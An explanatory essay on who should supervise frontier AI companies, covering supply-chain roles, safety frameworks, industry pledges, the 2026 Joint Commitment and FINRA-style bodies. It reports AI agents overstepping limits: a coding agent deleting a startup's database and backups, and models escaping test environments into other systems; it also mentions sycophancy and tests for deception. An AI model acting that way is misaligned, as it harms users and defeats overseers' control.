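# Who should supervise AI companies: industry self-supervision and the shared responsibility of companies, governments, users and third parties

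## Who can supervise AI, and what each party knows and controls

The companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) mostly test their own systems, write their own safety policies and decide when a product is ready for release. They know more about these systems than anyone else, and they profit from releasing them. People therefore disagree about how far the industry can supervise itself, and about what everyone else should do. Much of the disagreement concerns frontier models, the general-purpose models that are at or near the highest capability of their time. A model is the trained program at the core of a product such as ChatGPT, and "general-purpose" means the same model can write software, summarise a contract or answer a medical question.

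Supervising an AI system means setting safety rules for it, checking that people follow them, and stepping in when they don't. Five kinds of party can do some of this work. The developer is the company that trains the model. The deployer is the organisation that builds the model into a product or uses it in its own work. The user gives the system instructions or relies on its output. Governments make and enforce the law. Third parties are outsiders who check or influence safety, such as auditors, insurers and independent researchers.

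### One product, from training to use

A failure in April 2026 involved most of these parties. PocketOS, a startup that supplies software to car rental businesses, was using Cursor, a programming tool running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. The tool worked as an agent, meaning it could carry out steps on a computer by itself as well as answer questions. According to *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in the incident monitor of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), the agent misread a routine task and deleted the company's entire live database and all its backups. The outage lasted 30 hours.

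Several organisations had shaped that agent before it did any damage. Anthropic trained the model, the company behind Cursor built it into a tool that could run commands, and PocketOS used the tool on its own systems. The car rental businesses had no part in any of these decisions, but the failure disrupted their work too.

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) describes the same supply chain in general terms. A developer creates the model, one or more deployers adapt it, a user produces output with it, and a recipient is affected by that output. Developers know their models' limitations and past failures, but not how people will use the models. Deployers are often smaller and less technically capable, yet they customise the model for the settings where harm occurs. Users understand best what depends on the output, but may never hear of a weakness that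 someone earlier in the chain found.

Reed and colleagues give three reasons why the missing knowledge isn't shared. Firms keep it confidential, a firm may not realise that it has created a risk, and some risks appear only when separately built parts are combined, so that "no single actor in the chain has a complete picture". PocketOS looks like an example of the third. Its founder, Jer Crane, blamed Cursor and Claude but also Railway, the cloud company that held the data, according to Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds*. Railway's interface wiped the backups along with the database, and the agent's mistake would have done far less harm if the backups had survived.

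In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) documented 30 widely used agents and found that nearly all depend on the GPT, Claude or Gemini model families. A flaw or a repair in one family can therefore affect many products.

One organisation can hold two roles. PocketOS acted as a deployer when it decided what the agent could reach, and whoever gave the agent its task was the user. The European Union's AI Act defines these roles differently. It calls a firm that develops a model or builds it into a system a "provider", and uses "deployer" only for the organisation that puts the finished system to use.

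### Preventing harm and answering for it

Supervising AI means preventing harm through testing, limits on what a system may do, and monitoring once it runs. Responsibility, in the sense of answering for harm, means explaining what happened, repairing the harm, and perhaps paying compensation or a fine. Debates about AI companies often treat the two as one question. Norhashim's *AI Governance Roundtable #1* records a discussion in which people from industry, government and universities in Singapore made much the same distinction, between allocating responsibility after an incident and continuing supervision through monitoring, audits and recalls.

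The party best placed to prevent a harm may not be the one held accountable for it. Suppose a bank uses an AI system that treats some customers unfairly because of a flaw in how the developer trained it. The developer was better placed to prevent the harm, but the bank's regulator will hold the bank accountable. Reed and colleagues think this mismatch is common because most regulation puts the risk of failure on the user, including risks the user can neither understand nor control.

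Liability rules can encourage or discourage supervision. A firm that expects to pay for harm has a reason to prevent it. But close monitoring produces records that a regulator can use as evidence, and Reed and colleagues warn that firms may therefore prefer to stay ignorant.

### What each party has and lacks

*A Roadmap for Big Model* (2022), a long survey of research on large AI models that predates ChatGPT, argued that governing these models requires government, their developers, their users and third parties. It recommended that each contribute what it does best, and that the arrangements change as the technology does. The survey drew on principles that a Chinese government committee issued in 2019, one of which was "Shared Responsibility". It gave little detail on who should do what, and left the participants to divide the work among themselves.

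A firmer version of the argument starts with what supervision requires. A supervisor needs information about the system, the power to change it, and an incentive to be careful, since a party that benefits from ignoring problems probably will ignore them. Somebody also needs public authority, the legal right to give orders to people who have not agreed to take them. If one party had all of these, the others could leave supervision to it.

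| Party | Information about the system | Power to change it | Incentive to be careful | Public authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Most about training, tests and known failures; little about particular uses | Greatest: can retrain a model, and restrict or withdraw one it hosts | Mixed: reputation and lawsuits against the rewards of releasing early | None |
| Deployer | Knows the product and its setting; relies on the developer for the rest | Chooses the model, its tools and its permissions | Mixed: wants to keep customers, and to avoid liability for what it cannot control | None |
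| User | Knows the task and what depends on it; little about the model's limits | Over instructions, and whether to act on the output | Strong when the user bears the harm, weaker when others do | None |
| Government | Little of its own; depends on company reports and scarce experts | Indirect: can order a change or a halt that others must carry out | Mixed: must protect the public, and wants the industry to grow | Yes, within its borders and its laws |
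| Third parties | What companies show them, or what they can find from outside | None directly; can publish findings, refuse approval or raise a premium | Varies, partly with who pays them | None, unless a law grants some |

No party in the table has everything that supervision requires. Developers come closest on information and power, but outsiders see only part of what developers know. Staufer and colleagues looked for eight kinds of safety information on each of 30 AI agents, 240 entries in all, and found nothing public for 135. Only four agents had published safety evaluations of the agent itself. Companies may have run other tests without publishing them, but governments and customers cannot rely on tests they have not seen.

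Governments have trouble even with the information they do receive. Reed and colleagues doubt that regulators have the expertise to piece together system-wide risks from company reports, and suggest that the large AI companies might have to do the analysis instead. (Microsoft paid for the research, which is worth remembering at that point.)

The case against leaving everything to developers rests mostly on their incentives. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts in three rounds of anonymous ratings, and the experts could read one another's reasons and revise their scores. For most of the 24 risks in the survey, the experts placed the highest responsibility on developers of general-purpose AI and on governments, regulators and standards bodies. They judged users and other affected people the most vulnerable and gave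 them at most moderate responsibility. These are opinions, and the survey's definition of responsibility included the capability to act, which was bound to raise developers' ratings. Still, the results show a clear split between those who can act and those who get hurt. Saeri and colleagues call this moral hazard, the economists' term for one party taking risks while others bear the consequences. A developer that slows down for safety bears the losses from the delay, while most of the benefit goes to society at large.

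*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) matched 1,901 AI incidents to the reports that the companies involved had filed with the US securities regulator. The filings mentioned the relevant kind of risk for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security breaches, but for only 2% of harms to society, such as damage to the news media or to democratic processes. Companies themselves reported fewer than 2% of the incidents. Securities law requires companies to disclose only what a reasonable investor would want to know, so the gap does not prove concealment. But it suggests that a duty to inform investors will bring out the risks that threaten the company and leave out most others.

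Users have some power over what an AI model does because they write the prompts, the instructions it acts on. *The Ethics of Prompt Engineering* (2026) treats careful prompting as a duty, but says it cannot make up for faults in a model's design or in an institution's rules. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) adds that software companies have sometimes left users to manage risks over which they had no practical control.

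Only governments have public authority. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority temporarily prohibited ChatGPT over its handling of personal data, which no auditor or customer could have done. But public authority has limits. When Ofcom, the British communications regulator, investigated illegal AI-generated images on the platform X, it could examine how X dealt with the risk that people would encounter them. According to Reed and colleagues, Ofcom's powers did not cover the creation of such images by the standalone Grok service.

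Third parties can influence AI providers without having authority over them. Allmendinger and colleagues cite an earlier audit in which independent researchers published gaps in several AI systems' error rates. The providers later narrowed those gaps.

### From self-regulation to government regulation

Forms of supervision differ mainly in who writes the rules and who can enforce them. Under self-regulation, or self-supervision, companies set and check their own safety rules, alone or together, without being legally required to. One example is a developer's safety framework, a published policy on which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Another is the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, a voluntary agreement that companies signed at the White House on 29 September 2026.

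*AI Regulation and Capitalist Growth* (2025) notes that supporters of self-supervision say the industry is often best placed to respond quickly as the technology changes. The main limit, according to *Beyond Training* (2026), a study of ways to govern models while they are running, is that a voluntary body can bind its members but not a company that stays out or somebody who modifies a model with open weights. Weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who has them can run the model without its developer.

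A self-regulatory organisation has more control over the companies that belong to it. It is a private body, funded by an industry, that makes rules for its members and can discipline them. Under co-regulation, industry writes or applies the detailed rules, and a public authority approves, oversees or enforces them. Parts of the EU's AI Act resemble this. The developer of a system that the Act classes as high-risk can show that the system meets European technical standards, and the system is then presumed to comply with the law. Private standards bodies, whose committees include company engineers, draft those standards.

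Under direct government regulation, public authorities write the rules and enforce them. Britain has such a regime for "critical third parties" in finance. The Treasury can designate a supplier, potentially an AI company, if its failure could threaten the stability of the financial system. The regulator then reviews the supplier every year. The supplier must also run scenario tests and submit a yearly self-assessment, so it still does much of the checking itself.

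Several parties normally share supervision. *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance* (2025) describes an approach called smart regulation, in which the state, the industry and outside groups acting as "surrogate regulators" can enforce the rules, alone or in combination. Britain's financial regulator already uses banks in a similar way. It requires them to make sure that their technology suppliers disclose serious problems and give auditors access, and the banks write these requirements into their contracts with suppliers.

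### Where things go wrong

A fault can enter at any stage of a system's life, and the stage usually points to the party that could have caught it.

- Design: the Dutch tax authority used a scoring system that marked thousands of benefit applicants from certain minorities as suspected of fraud, as Reed and colleagues recount.
- Testing: Microsoft released the chatbot Tay on Twitter in 2016 without having found out how easily it would turn racist, and quickly withdrew it (*A Roadmap for Big Model* calls it a classic example).
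- Deployment: PocketOS ran its agent on live systems instead of keeping it in a test environment, according to Jacobs, in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)*.
- Monitoring: an agent that nobody was watching reportedly wiped a finished television season, in Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*.
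- Use: an official approves every recommendation that a system makes without reading it.

These categories of fault are easier to define than to apply. At PocketOS, an agent deleted data without checking first, which suggests a fault in design or testing. The agent's access to live systems was a fault in deployment. A single command could also erase the backups, which was a fault in a service outside the AI supply chain. Crane's account stresses the agent and the cloud company, while Jacobs's stresses the access, and both could be right.

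The Dutch tax authority argued that no human had decided to discriminate and that the problem was a poorly understood model. The Dutch data protection authority rejected this argument because an organisation takes on responsibility when it deploys such a system and uses its output.

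## The case for companies supervising themselves

People can think AI companies are biased and still want them to supervise themselves. Defenders of self-supervision mostly argue that the alternatives are worse, because governments know too little and laws take years, while a risky model needs checking now. The Joint Commitment of September 2026 gave them something specific to defend. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, Londoño (2026) called it "in many ways a positive step" towards a self-regulation standard for frontier models, though one that left other questions unanswered.

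Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, some of whom worked for OpenAI or Google DeepMind, gave a more limited endorsement earlier, in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023). They called industry self-regulation "an important first step" but thought governments would still have to help create safety standards and make sure companies met them.

### What companies can do that others cannot

A developer can examine a model during training, test a version that has no safeguards yet, and retrain it if the results are bad. Outsiders usually see only the finished product. President Trump made this point to reporters after the signing of the Joint Commitment: "It's very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models" (quoted in Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*).

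Dangerous capabilities can also appear without warning. Anderljung and colleagues gave this as one reason frontier models are hard to regulate, since a developer may not know what a model can do until after training, and sometimes not until people are using it. A legislator who lists forbidden capabilities in advance will probably miss some, and engineers who work with the model every day are more likely to notice them.

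Events in 2026 partly support this. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes several failures that the companies themselves disclosed. Anthropic reported four cases in which Claude models got from a test environment onto the internet and entered other organisations' systems without permission. Meta and OpenAI disclosed incidents in which models reached beyond their test environments.

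But executives don't always act on what their staff know. Duball also relates a New York Times report about the hacking of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in an incident involving OpenAI's systems. According to the report, OpenAI employees had raised concerns about cybersecurity months earlier, and executives ignored them. If the report is right, OpenAI's staff had the knowledge that defenders of self-supervision say companies have, but nobody outside could act on it.

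The other major advantage of self-supervision is speed. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users and agree with them too readily, and it began withdrawing the update three days later. A regulator would hardly have opened an inquiry by then. However, OpenAI acknowledged in *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025) that some of its expert testers had felt before the release that the model's behaviour was slightly off. The company went ahead because its other tests and early users' reactions looked good.

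Legislation moves far more slowly. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and the Act's duties for developers of general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. In the United States, a House of Representatives task force published its proposals on AI in December 2024. By September 2026, according to Duball, House Speaker Mike Johnson had told reporters that technological progress had "rendered obsolete" that work. Johnson also called consensus "elusive", though, and disagreement among legislators slows legislation on any subject.

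A company can also apply one standard to a model everywhere it sells it, while a government's orders apply only within its jurisdiction. Companies from the United States, Canada, France, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and China made a set of safety commitments at a summit in Seoul in 2024, and no legislature has authority over all of those countries. But companies will find it easiest to agree on an undemanding standard.

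Finally, companies can try out a practice before it becomes compulsory. The best example is the safety framework. Anthropic published one in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind soon did the same. The Seoul signatories then each promised to publish one. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, now requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and follow it, and signatories to the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI commit to something similar. Legislators had working examples to copy, which probably saved them years, and the companies got to shape the requirement before it became law.

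### How a safety framework works

Most safety frameworks follow the same steps, though they use different terms. The company decides which capabilities would be dangerous and at what level, then tests each new model for them. If a model reaches that level, the company must have certain safeguards in place, and someone then decides whether to release it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, first published in December 2023 and revised in April 2025, is a fairly clear example.

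The 2025 version tracks three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. Each has two capability thresholds, "High" and "Critical". A model counts as High in biology if it could meaningfully help a novice (someone with basic technical training) create a known biological or chemical threat. It counts as Critical if, for example, it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one. Because the thresholds describe what a model could do in the world, no single test score can establish whether a model has crossed one.

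OpenAI therefore uses several kinds of test. It can repeat automated tests on many versions of a model. Where they leave doubt, it can add slower work, such as having specialists try to get dangerous help out of the model. All of these tests measure the danger indirectly, since nobody will ask a novice to build a weapon. A model that answers difficult virology questions correctly may still be of little use to a beginner in a laboratory, so a test can overstate the danger. Tests can also understate it, because a poor result may only mean that the testers didn't find the right way to ask.

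If a model's result is High, OpenAI must have safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm before releasing it. If the result is Critical, OpenAI must have such safeguards during development too, and it promises to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would be good enough.

In the last step, a group of OpenAI employees called the Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results and safeguards and makes a recommendation. The company's leadership decides whether to accept it, and a board committee oversees the process.

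In July 2025 OpenAI applied these steps to ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web and operate a computer. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but it treated the system as High anyway. It released the product with safeguards that included training the model to refuse dangerous requests and two layers of automatic monitoring. A fast program picked out conversations about biology, and a slower model then judged whether the answers were safe to give.

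Self-supervision worked here much as its defenders hope, because OpenAI brought in the safeguards on a suspicion rather than waiting for proof. But OpenAI had also written the threshold, run the tests and judged the safeguards adequate, and it was going to sell the product. Another company with a similar doubt and a competitor about to release might have decided differently without breaking its own rules.

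A company can also change its framework. OpenAI's 2023 framework tracked persuasion, the risk that a model could be used to change people's beliefs, as a separate category. The 2025 version dropped that category and left the matter to other policies. It also lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risk has really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the competitor's. Easy revision is useful when the science changes every few months, but it also means that a framework binds the company less than it appears to.

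### What companies have promised together

A company that holds back alone may lose customers to one that doesn't. Joint pledges are meant to ease that problem by getting competitors to accept the same duties at the same time.

In 2019 China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, a body with official backing, made an early attempt at self-supervision by releasing a draft Joint Pledge on self-discipline for comment. Companies were to keep AI safe and controllable, protect privacy, and make clear who was responsible for what. These were mostly principles, so a company could have signed the pledge without changing much.

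The commitments that the White House obtained in July 2023 were more practical. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI promised to have models tested by their own staff and by outsiders before release, protect model weights from theft, publish their systems' capabilities and limitations, and develop ways of marking AI-generated content. O'Brien and Miller noted at the time that some of the commitments called for outside oversight but did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable. Eight more companies joined that September. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2024) announced Apple as the 16th signatory.

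In Seoul in May 2024, another group of 16 companies went further, promising to set thresholds at which a model's risks would become intolerable and to publish safety frameworks explaining how they would stay below them. If they couldn't stay below them, they promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". Taken literally, this could cost a company more than any other joint pledge, since it might have to abandon a finished model, although each company sets its own thresholds.

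In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, made comparable promises by signing the industry alliance's AI Safety Commitments. They agreed to set up safety teams, test models before release, secure their data and infrastructure, and be more open about how their models work. Singer's *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (2025) noted how closely these promises resembled Western developers' earlier pledges. An expanded version of the commitments followed in July 2025, with more on international cooperation and the risks of frontier models. The Chinese companies, however, were adding promises to existing law, which already required providers of public chatbots to register with the authorities and pass a security assessment.

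Two declarations in late 2026 used broader language again. Ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, joined six countries in signing the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), they promised shared alerts about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. Google and Meta did not sign.

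The Dumfries House Principles came a few weeks later, after two months of negotiation that King Charles III had started with a meeting in Scotland. The Ditchley Foundation, a British nonprofit that holds conferences on relations with the United States, drafted the ten principles. The signatories pledged to build models that are "safe, honest and transparent by design", to keep humans in control and to protect the environment. LaCasse reports in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that it is unclear how binding the principles are.

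| Pledge | Signatories | Main duties | Who checks | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint Pledge, China, 2019 (draft) | Meant for the Chinese AI industry | General principles on safety, privacy and responsibility | Each company | None |
| White House commitments, 2023 | 7 companies, later 16 | Test before release, protect weights, report limitations | The company and outside testers; no auditor named | None |
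| Seoul commitments, 2024 | 16 companies at first | Publish a safety framework; hold back a model whose risks stay too high | Each company, which must explain any role for outsiders | None |
| AI Safety Commitments, China, 2024 | 17 companies | Safety teams, tests before release, security, openness | Mainly each company | None in the pledge |
| Joint Commitment, September 2026 | 6 companies | Internal controls and three levels of checking | Internal team, outside auditor, board committee | None announced |
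| Paris Call, November 2026 | 10 companies and 6 countries | Outside testing "where appropriate", incident alerts | Outside testers, in some cases | None reported |
| Dumfries House Principles, December 2026 | Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and others | Safe and honest design, human control, care for the environment | Nobody named | Binding force unclear |

The penalties have barely changed since 2019. Checks on compliance have changed more, at least in the Joint Commitment, which requires every signatory to bring in an outside auditor. Whether companies keep such promises without a penalty must be judged separately, from their record.

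### The Joint Commitment

The Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities is also known as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). The text fills one page, and the signatures are on another. It starts from the principle that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", then sets out what the signatories call four layers of controls and audits.

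The basic layer is a set of internal controls. Each company is to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, meaning how well their behaviour matches what the developer intended, during training and after release. This monitoring covers areas including cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. According to the Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*, companies must also ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", which is clearly a response to incidents in the preceding months.

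The people who run a control should not be the only ones who judge whether it works. An internal team therefore checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems. An outside auditor or evaluator then independently assesses the same controls. At the top, an independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of these people and makes sure the company deals with what they find. Banks have long organised their risk management in a similar way.

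The design has a large gap because an auditor is to assess whether the controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what is intended. A company with weak controls that work as designed could pass. The four layers also don't include a level of risk at which a company must stop, although Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI all promised in Seoul to set one. The two pledges could work well together if the Seoul thresholds defined what is too dangerous and the new auditors checked whether companies respect them, but the Joint Commitment doesn't require this.

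Six executives signed the accord alongside Trump: chief executives Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta; OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman; Elon Musk for xAI; and Jensen Huang for Nvidia, which mainly makes the chips that AI runs on. Kanchwala reports in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* that Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, and Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, attended the White House event but did not sign. Amazon and Microsoft had both joined the 2023 commitments, and both build frontier models or sell access to them, so their absence meaningfully reduces the accord's coverage. The accord does not cover Chinese developers either.

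The signatories and their hosts described the agreement differently. Trump called it "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution, while Speaker Johnson called it voluntary. Zuckerberg and Amodei described it as a start. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility", which Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, took to mean that he considered the job done. The text is consistent with either view. The companies accept that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time, as quoted in webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026). They also agreed to meet regularly to update their standards.

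Trump spoke of a ten-person board to police AI safety, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump, tech moguls, release AI deal following White House luncheon*. The government first set up a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. In October it told the companies to report incidents, as Stan (2026) describes in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the chief AI officer of the National Security Agency, welcomed the task force in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success*. He thinks self-regulation can be effective, but that safety and public trust also require companies to work with the government and others. His view is much closer to that of Anderljung and colleagues than to the idea that the industry should police itself.

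The September text contained no dates. On 3 December the task force met the six companies, with SpaceX representing Musk's side because it had taken over xAI. That evening the White House published a set of deadlines on X, which Stan (2026) details in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal monitoring team, hire an outside auditor, and announce a timetable for its technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and, in a softer commitment than the others, "aim" to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

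For defenders of self-supervision, three months from a one-page promise to an auditor under contract is a respectable pace. But hiring an auditor is the easy part, and no date has been set for the auditors to finish their work. They will arrive a month before the minimum standards are due, so a full assessment against those standards can hardly begin before February. LaCasse describes the deadlines as binding but adds that nobody knows what will happen to a company that misses one. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a report by the news site Semafor that calls the accord itself "nonbinding".

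## The case for an industry body with power over its members

The Joint Commitment has no announced penalty for companies that break it, and it doesn't bind companies that never signed. A self-regulatory organisation (SRO) with legal backing could deal with both problems. Companies would still write most of the rules, but every frontier developer would have to join, and the organisation could punish members that broke the rules. The usual model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private body that regulates firms trading shares and bonds for customers in the United States.

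The main argument for an industry body with power over its members is about competition. Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, argues that developers skimp on safety because they can lose customers and investors if they release slowly, and that rules binding all of them would remove that pressure. Thomas also thinks an industry body would know more than a government agency, because it could pay market wages and borrow staff from the companies, and that it could revise its rules much faster than Congress can.

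### How FINRA works

FINRA is private, but brokerage firms must belong to it in order to trade. They have no alternative, whereas a company that sells shares to the public can choose which stock exchange to list on, and so which exchange's rules to follow. FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, and their fees pay for a budget of $1.3 billion. That is almost as large as the budget of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that supervises FINRA.

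FINRA's rules cover matters such as fraud, record-keeping and the treatment of customers. Its board approves a proposed rule and then files it with the SEC. In June 2026, the board approved a proposal to let firms keep inspecting their offices remotely (FINRA, *Report on June Meeting*, 2026). A minor change takes effect as soon as FINRA publishes it, and the SEC has 60 days to reverse it. A major change first needs public comment and the SEC's approval, a process that Thomas says often takes a few months. FINRA filed a change to its corporate financing rules on 22 January 2026, and the SEC was still dealing with it on 23 April (SEC, 2026).

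FINRA also examines its members and investigates suspected violations. It can fine a firm, order it to compensate customers, suspend it or bar it permanently. A firm that objects can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC, and finally to a federal court.

FINRA's board has 22 to 25 members. According to its *Election Notice* (2026), one seat goes to the chief executive, ten go to the industry and the rest go to public members, so public members outnumber industry members.

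Most of FINRA's power comes from federal law. If AI companies set up a body with the same departments and rulebook but without that legal backing, it would be much weaker.

| Power | What the law gives FINRA | What a voluntary AI body could do |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | Firms must join in order to trade | Accept companies that want to join |
| Fees | Firms must pay to stay in business | Charge members, who can leave |
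| Rules | Bind every firm, under SEC review | Bind companies that agree to them |
| Examinations | Firms must cooperate | Inspect what members agree to show |
| Fines | Enforceable, with appeals to the SEC and the courts | Collect only what members have accepted by contract |
| Expulsion | Ends a firm's brokerage business | Ends a membership; the company can still release models |

The power to expel members matters most. A brokerage firm obeys FINRA because it cannot operate without membership, while an AI company that left a voluntary body would lose some reputation but keep its customers.

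The law also protects FINRA from antitrust claims. Competitors that agree to delay their products may be breaking competition law, but Congress has written the SRO structure into statute, so FINRA can hold rival firms to common standards without that risk. A voluntary AI body would have no such protection, and its members would probably hesitate most over the most important agreements, such as a joint decision to hold back a dangerous kind of model.

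Thomas would start from the Frontier ModelForum, an industry group that coordinates risk management and included every major frontier developer except xAI in April 2026. Congress would create a new agency to supervise the Forum and require every company above certain levels of computing power, revenue and research spending to join. If a member's model scored above a set level on a test of biological risk, the company would have to run further tests, submit the results, and improve its safeguards if they were inadequate. If the company released the model before completing these steps, the Forum could suspend the model and fine the company. If the Forum did nothing, the agency could go to court itself.

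### Hassabis's proposal

Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, brought the idea much wider attention on 14 July 2026 with *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. It called for a US standards body modelled on "a federally overseen public-private partnership or self-regulatory organisation", with FINRA as the example.

The body would cover any model that scored above certain thresholds on a set of benchmarks (standard tests of capability), regardless of the model's country of origin or whether its weights were open. It would choose the benchmarks itself and update them regularly. Developers of weaker models, such as most start-ups and universities, would be exempt. Benchmark scores measure danger more directly than computing power and revenue, the criteria Thomas uses. But somebody has to test a model before anyone knows whether the rules apply to it.

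Developers would share such models with the body for review "up to 30 days before release". The tests would cover cybersecurity, biological threats and other high-risk areas. Tests of AI agents could also check for signs of deception and attempts to get around safety limits. Federal agencies and the US National Laboratories would help with national security tests. The companies would advise on the first tests, but Hassabis wants the body to develop its own later and keep them secret, because a developer that knows the questions can train a model to answer them.

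Thirty days is a maximum in this wording, so a company that handed over its model three days before release would apparently comply. The review also depends on a release, so a company could use a powerful model internally for months, perhaps to build the next one, before the body saw it. Hassabis suggests that the body could coordinate a slowdown among developers "if deemed necessary", but doesn't say who would decide that.

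He expects the industry to provide most of the funding, and says it would have to be substantial because the body needs excellent researchers and a lot of computing power. The board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source AI, but he doesn't say how many seats they would get or whether they could outvote the companies.

Participation would be voluntary at first. Once the tests had proved "effective and robust", a frontier model would have to pass them before its developer could deploy it in the United States. The testing service would then become a regulator and need government authority. The essay leaves open who would judge that the tests were ready and how a company could appeal against a failed test. It also mentions no fines. Hassabis's body could keep a model off the US market, which is a severe penalty, but it would otherwise have few of FINRA's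 disciplinary powers.

### From a federal plan to a private one

Three days after the essay appeared, Bloomberg reported that the White House was already reviewing a similar proposal, based on FINRA, that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped to develop. On 23 July, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy wrote in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, an article for the Council on Foreign Relations, that the industry and the administration could soon agree on such a body.

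Stan (2026) reports in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration and the plan for a federally supervised body stalled. It is unclear whether this order was the Treasury-backed proposal or a later version of it.

OpenAI said on 15 September that it was working with others on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies intended to set up the body without government oversight, citing unnamed people familiar with the plan. The companies hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027 and had tentatively named it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

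Stan adds that the Standards Authority would write rules on pre-release tests and incident reports, and decide what an outside auditor must do to be certified. Nobody had set out what the Authority could do to a member that ignored its rules. By early December 2026 the companies had apparently not launched it.

The planned Standards Authority would perform tasks similar to FINRA's but have none of its legal powers. It could still gain influence by certifying auditors. If the companies bound by the Joint Commitment hired only auditors certified by the Authority, three of the companies being audited would help decide who was fit to audit them.

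The government may return to the idea. Daws (2026) reported in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* in October that Jay Clayton, who leads the government's Super Intelligence Force, might permit industry leaders to establish an SRO for safety and security standards. But the task force has no statutory authority, as Stan (2026) pointed out in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*, so Clayton's permission might encourage companies to join but could not oblige them to. Congress made FINRA membership compulsory, and it would probably have to do the same for an AI body.

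### What the body could see and test

Nguyen and colleagues think choosing FINRA as the model was the easy part. They raise five unresolved questions, about independence, national security, legitimacy, access and talent, and measurement. They offer an answer to each and don't consider any a reason to delay.

Companies now decide whether outsiders may examine a model, one release at a time and under confidentiality agreements, so even a fully independent body could evaluate only what they let it see. Nguyen and colleagues would have each company commit to both money and access in a single agreement lasting several years, so that the company could not quietly withdraw either. The agreement would cover models that the company uses only internally, which closes one of the gaps in Hassabis's plan. Without a statute, such a contract is probably the closest an industry body can get to FINRA's power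 to examine its members. But a company that disliked the findings could refuse to renew the contract when it expired.

The body would also need people who can test frontier models properly, and most of them work for private companies. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the companies lend engineers to build shared testing tools, and that scholarships and stable careers be used to develop a profession of evaluators. They also want conflict-of-interest rules to keep evaluators from using the job as a route to employment at a frontier company. Thomas would go further and put the companies' own research and safety staff on the committees that write audit rules. That would bring in expertise quickly, but it would also let employees of the audited companies shape the audit.

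Measurement looks like the hardest of the five questions to settle,​ because the science is immature.

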